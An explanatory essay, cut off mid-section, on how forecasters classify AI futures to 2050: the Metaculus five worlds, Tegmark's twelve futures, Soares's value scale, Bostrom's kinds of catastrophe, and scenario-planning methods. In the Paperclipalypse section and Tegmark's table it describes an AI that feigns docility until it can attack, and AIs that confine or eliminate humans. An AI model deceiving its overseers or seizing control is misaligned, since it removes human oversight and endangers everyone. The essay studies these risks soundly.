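# AI futures to 2050: how forecasters classify outcomes from beneficial to catastrophic

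## What is a spectrum of AI futures, and why 2050?

A spectrum of AI futures is a list of possible outcomes of advanced artificial intelligence for humanity, ordered from beneficial to catastrophic. The best outcome is usually some form of shared abundance, and the worst is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-run potential. Forecasters put such lists on websites and in surveys and ask people how likely each outcome is. Government foresight teams use similar lists to check whether a policy would work in more than one kind of future.

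One such list has been open since January 2024 on Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from the public. *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) offers five answers: AI-Fizzle, Futurama, AI-Dystopia, Singularia and Paperclipalypse. They range from machines that act as benevolent gods to machines that wipe out humanity. Forecasters can revise their answers until 30 December 2049, and Metaculus plans to resolve the question on 1 January 2050. When 245 people had answered, Futurama was rated most likely, at just under 30%.

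The question combines several things that need separate names. A *scenario* is a coherent description of one way the future could go, without a claim that it will. Metaculus took its answers from the five scenarios in *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak. In one of them, Futurama, AI changes life about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, people go on using it as a tool, and the effect is good on the whole. A *storyline* is a single scenario told as a dated sequence of events. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations, cites as an example "What 2026 Looks Like", a detailed timeline that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and contrasts it with sets of scenarios that branch in several directions.

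An *outcome class* is a group of futures that a forecaster treats as alike because they end in a similar state. The five answers on Metaculus have to be outcome classes, even though Aaronson and Barak wrote them as scenarios. Nobody expects 2050 to match a two-paragraph sketch in every detail, so a person who puts 20% on Singularia must mean 20% on everything near enough to Singularia. It is unclear how near is near enough. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong complained that Aaronson and Barak's essay sorts whole collections of worlds by outcome, then labels each collection with one representative that lies far from the others. This leaves out the cases in between, where two forecasters might disagree about the right label.

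Each percentage is a *credence*, the probability a person assigns to a claim. *Resolution* means deciding which answer to a forecasting question was right, using a rule stated beforehand.

### Scenario, forecast and goal

People often confuse scenarios, which describe what could happen, with forecasts, which estimate how likely it is, and goals, which state what people want. For a town on a river, "the river comes over the wall after a wet spring" is a scenario, "the chance of that is 2% a year" is a forecast, and "no house should flood" is a goal. The scenario is bad if it makes no sense or leads nobody to think about anything new. The forecast is bad if floods come every five years, but floods would not show that the goal is wrong.

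Discussion of AI constantly mixes the three, sometimes for good reason. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) describes the problem as finding out which futures are possible and which to aim for or avoid. A spectrum also has a goal built in, since somebody must decide which end is good. That decision can affect which category a future falls into, as well as how the categories are ordered. When the physicist John Preskill asked in a comment on the essay where a world in which everyone becomes a cyborg would fit, Aaronson replied that it probably belonged to Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one thinks of cyborg life as heaven, hell or neither. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about life in 2050 and still choose different answers on Metaculus.

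### Two traditions that kept apart

Scenario planning began in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war there, described different ways one could start between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) reports that this work convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some desirable and some not.

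Kahn did not attach a likelihood to any of the paths. In *The Use of Scenarios*, which his Hudson Institute later put online, he answers the charge that scenarios are divorced from reality by noting that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device". He wanted scenarios to break the habit of assuming the future will resemble the present, and to make analysts work through details they could skip in an abstract discussion. He also advised planners not to consider only the most probable cases, because real events often seem implausible beforehand and sometimes even afterwards.

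Pierre Wack made the method famous in business. Since 1965, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell had used a system for planning six years ahead. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that they assumed a world of "more of the same". In his first experiment, at Shell's French company, he combined uncertainty about how much natural gas there would be with uncertainty about whether France would open up its oil market. Two values for each gave four futures, which Wack thought nearly useless because they restated uncertainties every manager already knew.

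By September 1972 Wack's team was presenting better scenarios to Shell's top management. In one family of scenarios, the oil-producing countries limited their output and prices rose sharply around 1975. The other family described what would have to go right for Shell's expansion to continue undisturbed, and one of its scenarios required what the team called three miracles. The actual disruption came in autumn 1973, two years earlier than in the scenarios. Wack acknowledges that the exercise had changed little until then, with no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acting on it.

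Wack and his colleague Ted Newland knew of other ways to study the future but rejected them. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, a history of the Shell team, report that American planners came to assign degrees of likelihood to outcomes, while a French school around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel concentrated on what should happen. Shell wanted neither forecasts nor goals, and asked only that a scenario be plausible. This account of American planners seems at odds with Kahn's own refusal to predict, but Millett's history suggests how both can be true. General Electric's planners put probabilities on their scenarios, and two of Kahn's colleagues at RAND devised a semi-quantitative method that others later built into software for computing how likely each scenario was.

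Shell also avoided calling one future good and another bad. Wilkinson and Kupers explain that with such a pair "there is nothing to learn in heaven, and no one wants to visit hell". Shell found it harder to keep likelihood out of its scenarios. Wack calls the family of scenarios with the supply crisis "the most likely outcome". Readers also seem to supply their own probabilities when scenarios come without them. In the mid-1970s, when the team usually offered three scenarios, managers were tempted to take the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 two became the norm.

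Historians of the method disagree about what Shell's scenarios described. Millett holds that Kahn's scenarios were sequences of events, whereas Wack's at Shell were alternative end states, whatever the route to them. Wilkinson and Kupers write that the state of the world at the final date mattered less to Shell than the clear logic of the story. Work on AI still uses both approaches, with storylines that resemble Kahn's sequences and outcome classes that resemble the end states Millett attributes to Wack.

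In probability forecasting, by contrast, forecasters must commit to a number and are scored on it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock is the field's best-known researcher. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes competitions that show which people, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities, and on which topics. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a very large one from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Most questions were about events between a month and a year away. The organisers used the Brier score, which penalises forecasters by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

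The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament and beat the simple average of the crowd. Its most accurate members were the original *superforecasters*, a name that now covers anyone with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments. Their reputation rests on hundreds of questions that got a definite answer within months, so the organisers could tell skill from luck.

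Scenario planners and forecasters have mostly worked separately. According to Tetlock and Scoblic's *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to judge anything beyond plausibility, while forecasters believe they can calculate odds. Tetlock and Scoblic want to combine the methods, and had already made that case to policymakers in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint method from RAND and Metaculus, gives five steps for combining them.

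A spectrum of AI futures also combines scenarios with forecasts, but usually without a set procedure. Aaronson and Barak wrote that they would not try to assign probabilities to their worlds, and Metaculus then invited the public to do so. The result departs from Shell's practice in two ways, because it attaches percentages to scenarios and places very good outcomes beside very bad ones. Planners still disagree about whether scenarios should have probabilities at all. Most of the difficulties with AI spectra come from a mismatch between what scenario writers and forecasters need. Scenario writers look for vivid cases that differ clearly from one another, since readers learn most from those. Forecasters need precisely defined classes that together cover every outcome, and vivid scenarios are rarely defined that precisely.

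### The two tests of a partition

Credences over a list of outcomes should add up to 100% only if the list is a *partition*, meaning that every possible future belongs to exactly one of the outcomes.

A list of possible outcomes can fail because its categories overlap or leave something out. If a forecast for tomorrow's weather offers only "sunny" and "rainy", a day with sun in the morning and rain after lunch fits both, and a dry grey day fits neither. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of some sun, a 50% chance of some rain and a 20% chance of both. The chance of sun, rain or both is then 60 + 50 − 20 = 90%, which leaves 10% for a dry grey day. The two answers add up to 110% because the mixed day is counted twice, even though they omit the grey day. If the form requires a total of 100%, the forecaster has to adjust the figures, perhaps to 55 and 45, and a reader can no longer tell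 how the mixed and grey days were counted.

Days can be classified by whether a rain gauge holds at least one millimetre of water at midnight. These two classes form a partition, since every day falls into exactly one of them, and anyone can check which by looking at the gauge. But they are less useful to someone planning a picnic than a looser description of the day would be. Designers of AI spectra face the same trade-off between classes that are easy to check and classes that are informative.

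Aaronson and Barak modelled their five worlds on a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who described five worlds corresponding to possible answers to open problems about which computations are easy and which codes can be secure. Impagliazzo's worlds exclude one another because each rests on definite mathematical conjectures, and the only uncertainty is which one people already live in. The future of AI also depends on laws, discoveries and social choices, and Aaronson and Barak warn that it may mix their worlds or fit none of them. They add that some people might call a given future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia.

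The five scenarios leave out mixtures and some other futures, which is not a fault in an essay meant to aid debate but becomes one when the list is used as a set of answers. The entry form on Metaculus shows forecasters how much of their total probability they have left to assign, so they have to assign any probability they give to mixtures and unlisted futures to the five listed ones. On the play-money prediction market Manifold, where somebody had copied the list, a user asked whether a future in which a world war halts AI research would count as AI-Fizzle.

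The classes can also overlap if humanity passes from one world to another, as Aaronson and Barak point out. For example, 2040 could look like Futurama and 2060 like Paperclipalypse. Judging outcomes at a fixed date removes this kind of overlap.

### Why 2050

2050 surely appeals partly because it is a round number, and it recurs in expert surveys and on forecasting sites. The date also has to be late enough for advanced AI to have arrived and had its effects, but near enough for people to plan for.

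The evidence on the first demand is mixed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects forecasts for artificial general intelligence, defined as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of this RAND review, and human researchers checked it. The central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power fall in the 2030s. If these estimates are right, there will be between ten and twenty years for the consequences to show before 2050.

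The margin is much thinner in the most recent large expert survey the review cites, from 2023. It asked when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) would arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. A respondent at that median sees only slightly better than even odds that HLMI will exist by 2050, let alone have transformed society. The median for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. These medians are unstable, having moved 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, since a survey the year before. So 2050 is later than most forecasts of when AI will become capable, but some forecasts put its transformation of the economy after 2050.

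The second demand is easier to meet. Shell's planners found a six-year planning horizon too short for an industry with long lead times, and in the 1960s they were already studying the year 2000. The Metaculus question had 26 years to run when it opened, which is within the range large organisations have tried to think about.

The Manifold market *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* uses the same five worlds but closes in 2150, because its creator considered 2050 "plausibly too early" for a correct resolution. The creator also conceded that both dates are too late for anyone betting for profit. The market will resolve according to the opinion of whoever moderates Manifold in 2150.

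Many scales have no date. The 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, also asked how good or bad high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be for humanity "in the long run", assuming it will exist at some point. The answers are *conditional forecasts*, probabilities given on the assumption that something else happens. Leaving out the date avoids the risk of judging too soon, but it means nobody can ever score the answers. It also changes what a percentage means. Someone who expects AI to serve people well until 2050 and destroy them in the following century should give a high probability both to Futurama on Metaculus and to the worst class on an undated scale.

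## Which outcomes do the best-known classifications distinguish?

There are four well-known ways to classify the long-run results of AI. One is the set of five worlds that Metaculus adopted from Aaronson and Barak. *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes twelve futures that could follow attempts to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a seven-step scale in 2022. The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four kinds in 2013.

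These authors sort futures by different criteria. Aaronson and Barak start from how much AI changes the world, while Tegmark's futures differ mainly in who ends up in control. Soares measures how much of the attainable value is achieved, and Bostrom looks for irreversible losses. The same future can therefore count as a success under one scheme and a catastrophe under another.

### Five worlds from three questions

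Aaronson and Barak published their essay in April 2023 with a flowchart that sorts AI futures into five worlds. The first question is whether AI fizzles, and if it does, that is the first world. If it doesn't, the remaining four worlds differ in whether civilisation recognisably continues and whether the result is good or bad.

In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls fairly soon. AI still takes over some jobs and makes others more productive, but it disappoints people who expected a revolution. Aaronson and Barak compare it to nuclear power, whose early promise has stayed mostly unfulfilled for decades. Many people would blame politics rather than engineering for that, and Aaronson and Barak wonder whether AI could fizzle for political reasons too. They add that it could also fizzle if the cost of data and computing power rose so steeply with each gain in reliability that humans remained the better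 choice for most jobs, partly because they need so little energy.

What counts as a fizzle depends on what people expected. When a reader asked which of the five worlds the present most resembled, Aaronson answered that it was AI-Fizzle by definition, since all five describe a change from the world of 2023. A forecaster who joins the Metaculus question in 2035 will compare outcomes with the world of 2035 and may judge a fizzle by a different standard.

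Futurama and AI-Dystopia share their technical assumptions. AI does much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, in some fields better than any human, but it remains a tool. In Futurama, people get used to this and feel no more inferior to AI than to a car that can outrun them. AI reduces poverty and widens access to food, health care and education. It also does harm, mostly through careless or malicious use. Operators treat the most complex systems as possible adversaries and limit in advance how much damage they could do.

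Futurama and AI-Dystopia have the same technology but differ in who owns it and what laws govern it. In AI-Dystopia, governments and companies use it for surveillance, while a tiny elite grows rich and huge numbers of people lose their jobs. Aaronson and Barak add that oppressive rulers have always depended on people who could refuse an order or quietly fail to carry it out, and that machines would free them from that dependence.

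In the remaining two worlds, Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AI no longer needs people to supply the ever-growing amounts of data and computing power that have made it more capable so far. It improves itself at an increasing pace and pursues its own goals in the physical world. Aaronson and Barak liken it to a new species that is to humans as humans were to *Homo erectus*. In Singularia, these AIs treat people kindly and give them unlimited abundance, either because somebody designed them well or because they kept something of their human origins. In Paperclipalypse, they are hostile or indifferent, and humanity dies out. The name refers to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

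In the usual version of that story, the AI pretends to be a docile tool until it is strong enough to attack, and until then the world looks like Futurama. When making a forecast, a forecaster may therefore be unable to see the answer to the flowchart's last question, whether the result is good or bad.

Aaronson and Barak deliberately chose extreme cases to bring out the assumptions behind arguments about risk, and the essay's caveats about omissions, mixtures and probabilities fit that purpose. They also show what each world would mean for regulation. To prevent AI-Dystopia, they recommend antitrust law and open science, which keep a few companies or governments from holding all the power. If the danger is Paperclipalypse, openness would give more people the means to build a lethal system. Aaronson agreed with a reader that the two dangers can justify opposite rules. Another reader thought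 this difference explained why people worried about AI so often talk past each other, with one camp trying to get Futurama instead of AI-Dystopia and the other Singularia instead of Paperclipalypse.

### Objections to the five worlds

Aaronson and Barak compare the disagreement over whether a future counts as Futurama or AI-Dystopia to one about the present, in which some people point out that modern technology has lifted billions out of poverty and others emphasise the inequality and suffering that remain. In the discussion below the essay, Aaronson called AI-Dystopia the most politically loaded of the five worlds. He suspected that people who predict it usually think society is already a dystopia because the wrong people hold power, and that they see AI mainly as a way for those people to gain more power. Since they disagree about who the wrong people are, two forecasters can choose AI-Dystopia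 for opposite reasons. A reader gave two examples, one in which fake images and propaganda destroy trust in governments and another in which governments use AI to monitor and punish dissent.

Daniel Paleka, who made the complaint about distant examples, added that two worlds differing only in one decision by one person could end in different classes. He concluded that the classification gives nobody anything to act on. That seems too strong, since Aaronson and Barak draw advice about regulation from it. But their advice is useful only to someone who knows which world is coming, and grouping futures by how they end does little to help predict that.

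Another reader, Malcolm S, showed the gap by placing the worlds on a grid. He scored the amount of change from 0 to 2 and its value from −2 to +2. AI-Fizzle is at (0, 0), Futurama at (1, +1), AI-Dystopia at (1, −1), Singularia at (2, +2) and Paperclipalypse at (2, −2). Nothing is at (2, 0), where life changes beyond recognition in ways that are partly good and partly bad. He thought such a future likely and associated it with the economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of emulated human minds. Aaronson replied that the essay does allow for futures that divide opinion. Malcolm S answered, correctly, that it does so only for moderate change. The essay presents Futurama as a world people would argue about, but assumes everyone would agree on whether a far stranger world is good.

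It is also unclear where moderate change ends. Aaronson suggested to a sceptical reader that the worlds lie on a continuum, so that a sufficiently extreme Futurama is in effect Singularia, and a sufficiently extreme AI-Dystopia is Paperclipalypse. If so, the question of whether civilisation recognisably continues has no natural cut-off, and forecasters who imagine the same future may answer it differently.

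The most heated exchange was about what belongs in Paperclipalypse. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments to picturing an AI with one strong and oddly specific goal. He co-founded the institute where Soares works and is among the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone. He wrote that a trained system could end up with thousands of desires, 90% of them easy to satisfy. If satisfying the other 10% takes all the resources of nearby galaxies, he argued, people survive only if one of those desires happens to require their survival. Yudkowsky meant paperclips to stand for any result that people would find worthless, however complicated the AI's motives.

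Barak replied that the essay presents the single goal only as the usual depiction of Paperclipalypse, and that a thousand strong goals would be much the same as one. He doubted that the goals would be strong. By a strong goal he meant one that requires using up the galaxies, and he claimed that humanity cannot currently think of any. Most people would recoil from a goal that used up even the Earth, and they have slowly learned to protect other species. He expected an intelligent machine to be cautious too, because it could not predict what it might need later. Harvard, his university, intends to last for centuries and has to manage its endowment carefully for the same reason.

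Two points in the discussion weaken this answer. Yudkowsky had said in the same comment that he would like to fill all available galaxies with intelligent and happy life, so at least one human has a goal that large. Another reader pointed out that an AI could keep its options open with a small zoo or a bank of human DNA. It would have good reason not to leave people free, since they might build a rival. Barak's argument therefore gives an AI some reason to preserve humans, but not to let them run their own affairs.

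Yudkowsky's correction makes Paperclipalypse a much larger class than the paperclip example suggests. One reader inferred that it must also be much likelier than Singularia, since far more possible sets of goals leave people out than include them. Aaronson objected that the number of possibilities gives a probability only if AI resembles a random draw from them. He gave an analogy from his own field, using Boolean functions, which are rules that turn a string of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. A randomly chosen Boolean function has many properties that almost none of the functions people care about share. Developers don't choose AI systems at random either, and they train them on an enormous amount of human writing. Aaronson did not find this reassuring and said it left him not knowing.

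### Tegmark's twelve futures

Tegmark's list of twelve futures includes one in which an AI keeps humans like zoo animals. Conn (2017) summarised all twelve in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. The table groups them by who holds control.

| Who holds control | Future | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligent AI | Benevolent Dictator | The AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve. |
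| A superintelligent AI | Protector God | The AI makes people happy by intervening so discreetly that many doubt it exists. |
| A superintelligent AI | Zookeeper | The AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. |
| A superintelligent AI with one task | Gatekeeper | The AI interferes only to prevent a second superintelligence, and technical progress stays limited for good. |
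| Humans and AIs together | Libertarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live in peace under property rights. |
| Humans who confine a superintelligence | Enslaved God | The AI produces immense wealth and technology, which its controllers use well or badly. |
| Humans without superintelligence | Egalitarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds abolish property and guarantee everyone an income. |
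| Humans without superintelligence | 1984 | A surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. |
| Humans without superintelligence | Reversion | People return to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish. |
| AIs, after humans have gone | Conquerors | The AI decides humans are a threat or a waste of resources and gets rid of them. |
| AIs, after humans have gone | Descendants | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs. |
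| Nobody | Self-destruction | Humans wipe themselves out by other means before they build a superintelligence. |

Other readers of the book have grouped the futures differently. SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, uses three categories: peaceful coexistence, human extinction and the prevention of superintelligence. The consultancy Innovation Vista uses much the same three. It puts Egalitarian Utopia under prevention because nobody there has an incentive to build a superintelligence, and it counts Zookeeper as peaceful coexistence with a friendly AI, even though the people in that world lament their fate. Grouping the futures by who is in control also obscures how well people live. It puts Zookeeper, where people are miserable, beside Benevolent Dictator, where most are content.

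Futures therefore cannot be ranked from good to bad by human control alone. Humans are in charge in 1984 and Reversion, and they cause Self-destruction. Enslaved God could be wonderful or terrible depending on who controls the AI. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an interactive map of 34 possible futures, uses two axes, one for how much control humans keep and another for how well they fare. Globaia notes that most of the futures on the map involve surrendering control. That majority reflects which futures the designers chose to include and is not evidence of how likely they are, since anyone could add more in which people stay in charge.

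Tegmark used his list to find out which future people would prefer. He invited them to vote online, as the interviewer mentions in IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*. An AI could hide like a Protector God and also block rivals like a Gatekeeper. Such overlaps do little harm in a vote, because someone who liked that combination could pick either, but a forecaster would have to know which one it counted as.

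Two of Tegmark's futures, Zookeeper and Descendants, do not fit neatly into Aaronson and Barak's five worlds. In Zookeeper, civilisation does not recognisably continue and the result is bad, but humanity survives, whereas the matching world, Paperclipalypse, ends in extinction. In Descendants, humanity disappears but approves of what replaces it. Isaac Grosof, commenting on the five worlds, said he felt no particular tie to his own species and would call a future Singularia if beings of any kind lived joyful and interesting lives in it. He could therefore count Descendants among the best outcomes, while anyone who judges outcomes by human survival would have to call it Paperclipalypse.

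### Soares's scale of attainable value

Soares sides with Grosof on this point, and counts value in any kind of mind. His essay *Superintelligent AI Is Necessary for an Amazing Future, but Far From Sufficient* (2022) contains a scale that owes many of its divisions to his colleague Rob Bensinger. It applies to everything that happens in what they call our universe-shard, the part of the universe that humanity could reach before it met a physical limit or the defended borders of an advanced alien civilisation. There are seven classes:

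- **Strong Utopia:** at least 95% of the future's potential value comes about.
- **Weak Utopia:** more than 5% of the value is lost, but the outcome is at least as good as a universe-shard full of glorious human civilisations, in which people realise their potential and far fewer bad things happen for no reason.
- **Pretty Good:** the outcome is worse than that, but at least as good as a universe-shard full of lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022.
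- **Conscious Meh:** the outcome is worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe-shard, and there is a lot of conscious experience.
- **Unconscious Meh:** the value lies in the same range, with little or no conscious experience.
- **Weak Dystopia:** the outcome is worse than an empty universe-shard.
- **Strong Dystopia:** the outcome is about as bad as physically possible.

Soares defines only the top boundary as a percentage and the others by comparison with imagined worlds. Soares also leaves it to readers to decide what has value, so two people can agree on the thresholds and still disagree about where a future belongs. But the scale covers the whole range from best to worst, unlike Aaronson and Barak's five worlds. Paperclipalypse is the worst of those five, whereas Soares places a universe full of tiny worthless objects two steps above the bottom, as an example of Unconscious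 Meh, because nobody in it suffers.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, uses a similar measure with different cut-offs in *No Easy Eutopia*. It calls a future a eutopia if it has at least 90% of the value of a "best feasible future", and mostly great if it has at least 50%. If both percentages were shares of the same total, a future with 92% of the possible value would be a eutopia for Forethought but fall short of Soares's Strong Utopia. However, Forethought's maximum is the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, which only one future in 10,000 would beat. Soares uses the future's whole potential value, which could be larger.

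Soares made conditional forecasts for four cases on his scale. In the first, humans build superintelligence and succeed in directing it at what they would ideally want. In the second, they build it and fail to do so. In the third, they somehow never develop advanced AI. In the fourth, a random alien species arrives with a superintelligence that serves its own goals. He thinks success would be drastically better than doing without superintelligence, which is plausibly much better than an alien takeover. He ranks the alien takeover, in turn, much higher than the likely result of humanity's current approach to AI, which he expects to leave a wasteland without value.

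Soares builds his forecast for a world without advanced AI from two estimates. He puts the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%, that aliens or an alien-built AI would eventually overpower humanity, and he guesses that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with AI. Taking a third of the 80% gives about a 27% chance that an alien AI takes over, which he rounds to 30%. The remaining 53% or so is the chance that the aliens themselves take over, which he rounds to 50%. That leaves a 20% chance that humans keep control. He calls his numbers rough and unstable, and admits he has hardly any argument for the one-third figure.

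If most of the attainable value lies far from Earth and takes superintelligence to realise, then giving up superintelligence for good is itself a catastrophe, as Soares says. People in Tegmark's Reversion scenario might live contentedly for thousands of years and still, by this measure, miss nearly all of that value.

### Bostrom's four kinds of catastrophe

Bostrom came to a similar conclusion in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) by asking which losses are permanent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* bases its definition of existential risk on his, and refers to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than human extinction. This wording leaves open whether Tegmark's Descendants scenario counts as extinction, because the machines that replace humanity also originate on Earth.

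Bostrom's four kinds depend on the idea of technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In *permanent stagnation*, it survives but never reaches maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover, or because progress plateaus. A *flawed realisation* is a technologically mature civilisation that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", meaning that it achieves only a small part of the value it could have had and that nobody can feasibly put it right. One of his examples is a rich civilisation of machines without consciousness, in which nobody can enjoy the wealth. In *subsequent ruination*, a mature civilisation has good prospects but later loses them permanently.

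Bostrom's four kinds of existential catastrophe describe when and how humanity loses its potential, and he does not rank them by how bad they are. The classification excludes all other outcomes, so a war that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation recovered. Neither would a fifty-year AI-Fizzle, the mildest of Aaronson and Barak's worlds. A fizzle that lasted forever and kept humanity from technological maturity would count as permanent stagnation, which is one of the four kinds, along with extinction.

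Bostrom advises maximising the chance of an "OK outcome", which he defines as any outcome without an existential catastrophe. This two-way division works well if nearly every future is either close to the best possible or close to worthless, because avoiding a worthless future would then usually mean getting one close to the best. It works less well if OK outcomes differ greatly in value. Forethought argues that reducing existential risk remains important, but that people who care about the long term should also try to improve the values, institutions and distribution of power that may become fixed during the coming century.

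### One future under four schemes

Suppose everyone is safe and prosperous, and AI systems make every important decision. They write the laws, run the economy and decide which research to pursue. People are healthy, choose their own friends and pastimes, and mostly like the arrangement.

On Aaronson and Barak's flowchart, this is probably Singularia. AI has not fizzled. It is no longer a tool, so civilisation does not recognisably continue, and the systems treat people much as the essay's benevolent gods would. The main doubt is whether civilisation continues. A forecaster might say it does, because families, schools and football clubs still exist, and would then have to choose between Futurama and AI-Dystopia. They might choose AI-Dystopia because people have lost the power to refuse.

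Tegmark would call a world where an AI is in charge and provides safety and plenty a Benevolent Dictator if people know about the AI's rule and approve of it. If the AI hid itself, he would call the same world a Protector God. If people came to resent their position, it would be closer to Zookeeper.

On Soares's scale, the rating of a happy future depends mostly on its size. The Milky Way alone has more than a hundred billion stars, so if twice as many good lives are worth twice as much, happiness around a single star is a tiny share of what was attainable. That future would then be Conscious Meh at best, and perhaps Unconscious Meh if one planet's experience doesn't count as a lot. If the same arrangement spread through the reachable universe, it could be Pretty Good or Weak Utopia.

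Bostrom classifies a future controlled by AI systems first by whether people could take back control. If they could, the loss of control is not permanent, so it is not an existential catastrophe. If they could not, the future may still be acceptable, provided the AI systems realise most of its potential. Bostrom calls the outcome flawed realisation if the systems reach technological maturity but fix the world in a state with only a small part of the value it could have had. He calls it permanent stagnation if they stop technology short of maturity.

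Two people can agree on all the facts about this world, including that the arrangement is permanent, and still classify it differently. One thinks a good future consists of people who are safe, healthy and content, and so classifies the world as Singularia and not as any kind of catastrophe. The other thinks much of a future's value depends on people deciding its direction themselves. This person classifies the world as a flawed realisation, because most of the value has been lost even though nobody is suffering. Bostrom acknowledges that putting a future in this class requires a value judgement, in this case about how much self-government is worth when people are doing well without it.

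The second person could answer Singularia on Metaculus and existential catastrophe in a survey that used Bostrom's definition without being inconsistent. Aaronson and Barak distinguish Singularia from Paperclipalypse by whether the AIs are kind to people or bring about their extinction, and these AIs are kind. Bostrom instead compares the world with the best that humanity could have achieved.

Someone who doesn't value self-government can also judge an outcome catastrophic, by believing that every good life that never comes to exist on other planets is a loss. A thought experiment from Forethought tests how far people accept this by offering a choice between a "common-sense utopia", where people are free and suffering is minimal, and a gamble with a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Most people's intuitions strongly favour the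 certain utopia. If the best case is worth 1 and extinction roughly 0, the gamble is worth about 0.1 on average, so a person who decides by averages and prefers the utopia must value it at more than a tenth of the best case. That could still be well below Forethought's 50% threshold for a mostly great future, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that a happy world around one star has only a hundred-billionth of the value available.

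These judgements can considerably change the probability someone gives for an existential catastrophe. Suppose two people each give a 5% chance to human extinction, 15% to permanent AI rule under which humans live comfortably, and nothing to any other catastrophe. If only the second person counts AI rule as an existential catastrophe, the first will put the probability at 5% and the second at 20%.

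## How are sets of scenarios and single storylines built?

Aaronson, Barak, Tegmark, Soares and Bostrom all sort futures by how they end, whereas foresight teams usually start from causes. These teams choose a few *drivers*, meaning factors that will shape the future and could turn out in more than one way, and work out what would follow from different combinations of those outcomes. Someone writing a single storyline instead works out what would happen next, year by year.

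### Two drivers, four futures

In the simplest method, a team lists the factors that could shape the outcome and picks the two that seem most important and most uncertain. It names two opposite results for each, crosses them to get four combinations, and writes a story about each. Wack used this method in his first experiment at Shell.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) bases its scenarios for 2030 on two drivers, the pace of AI progress and how well workers' skills prepare them for it.

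| | Widespread skills | Limited skills |
|---|---|---|
| **Exponential AI progress** | Supercharged Progress: productivity soars, and many jobs vanish while new ones multiply. | The Age of Displacement: firms automate faster than workers can retrain, and unemployment jumps. |
| **Incremental AI progress** | Co-Pilot Economy: teams of people and AI change most industries step by step. | Stalled Progress: productivity growth is patchy, and firms and regions with AI expertise take most of the gains. |

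Every future would fall into exactly one of the four boxes if the Forum fixed a threshold for each driver. But each story describes only a small part of its box. In Supercharged Progress, world economic growth approaches double digits and some governments experiment with a universal basic income. A world with fast AI progress, skilled workers and a ruinous trade war would belong in the same box but look quite different. A forecaster should therefore give the story a lower probability than the box, because the story adds details that could turn out wrong.

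The boxes also don't run neatly from good to bad. Even in Supercharged Progress, inequality widens and wages fall in most sectors.

A grid can treat only two uncertainties as drivers. The World Economic Forum's grid has no driver for whether AI systems stay under human control, so loss of control appears only as a background concern in Supercharged Progress. The method also works badly if the drivers are correlated. For example, if fast AI progress made retraining almost impossible, Supercharged Progress, one of the four scenarios, would be very unlikely.

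### Adding more drivers

*Morphological analysis* can handle more than two drivers. The team gives each driver a few possible settings, rules out pairs of settings that cannot coexist, and chooses a handful of the remaining combinations.

| Driver | Possible settings by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI progress | stalls, continues or speeds up |
| Office jobs | few, some or most disappear |
| Strongest models | secret, sold as a service or free to download |
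| International rules | none, voluntary standards or an effective ban on releasing the strongest models |
| Public trust in AI | low, mixed or high |

Five drivers with three settings each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The team could examine each one, but examining pairs of settings is quicker. Five drivers can be paired in 10 ways, and each pair of drivers has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of settings, so there are 90 pairs to judge.

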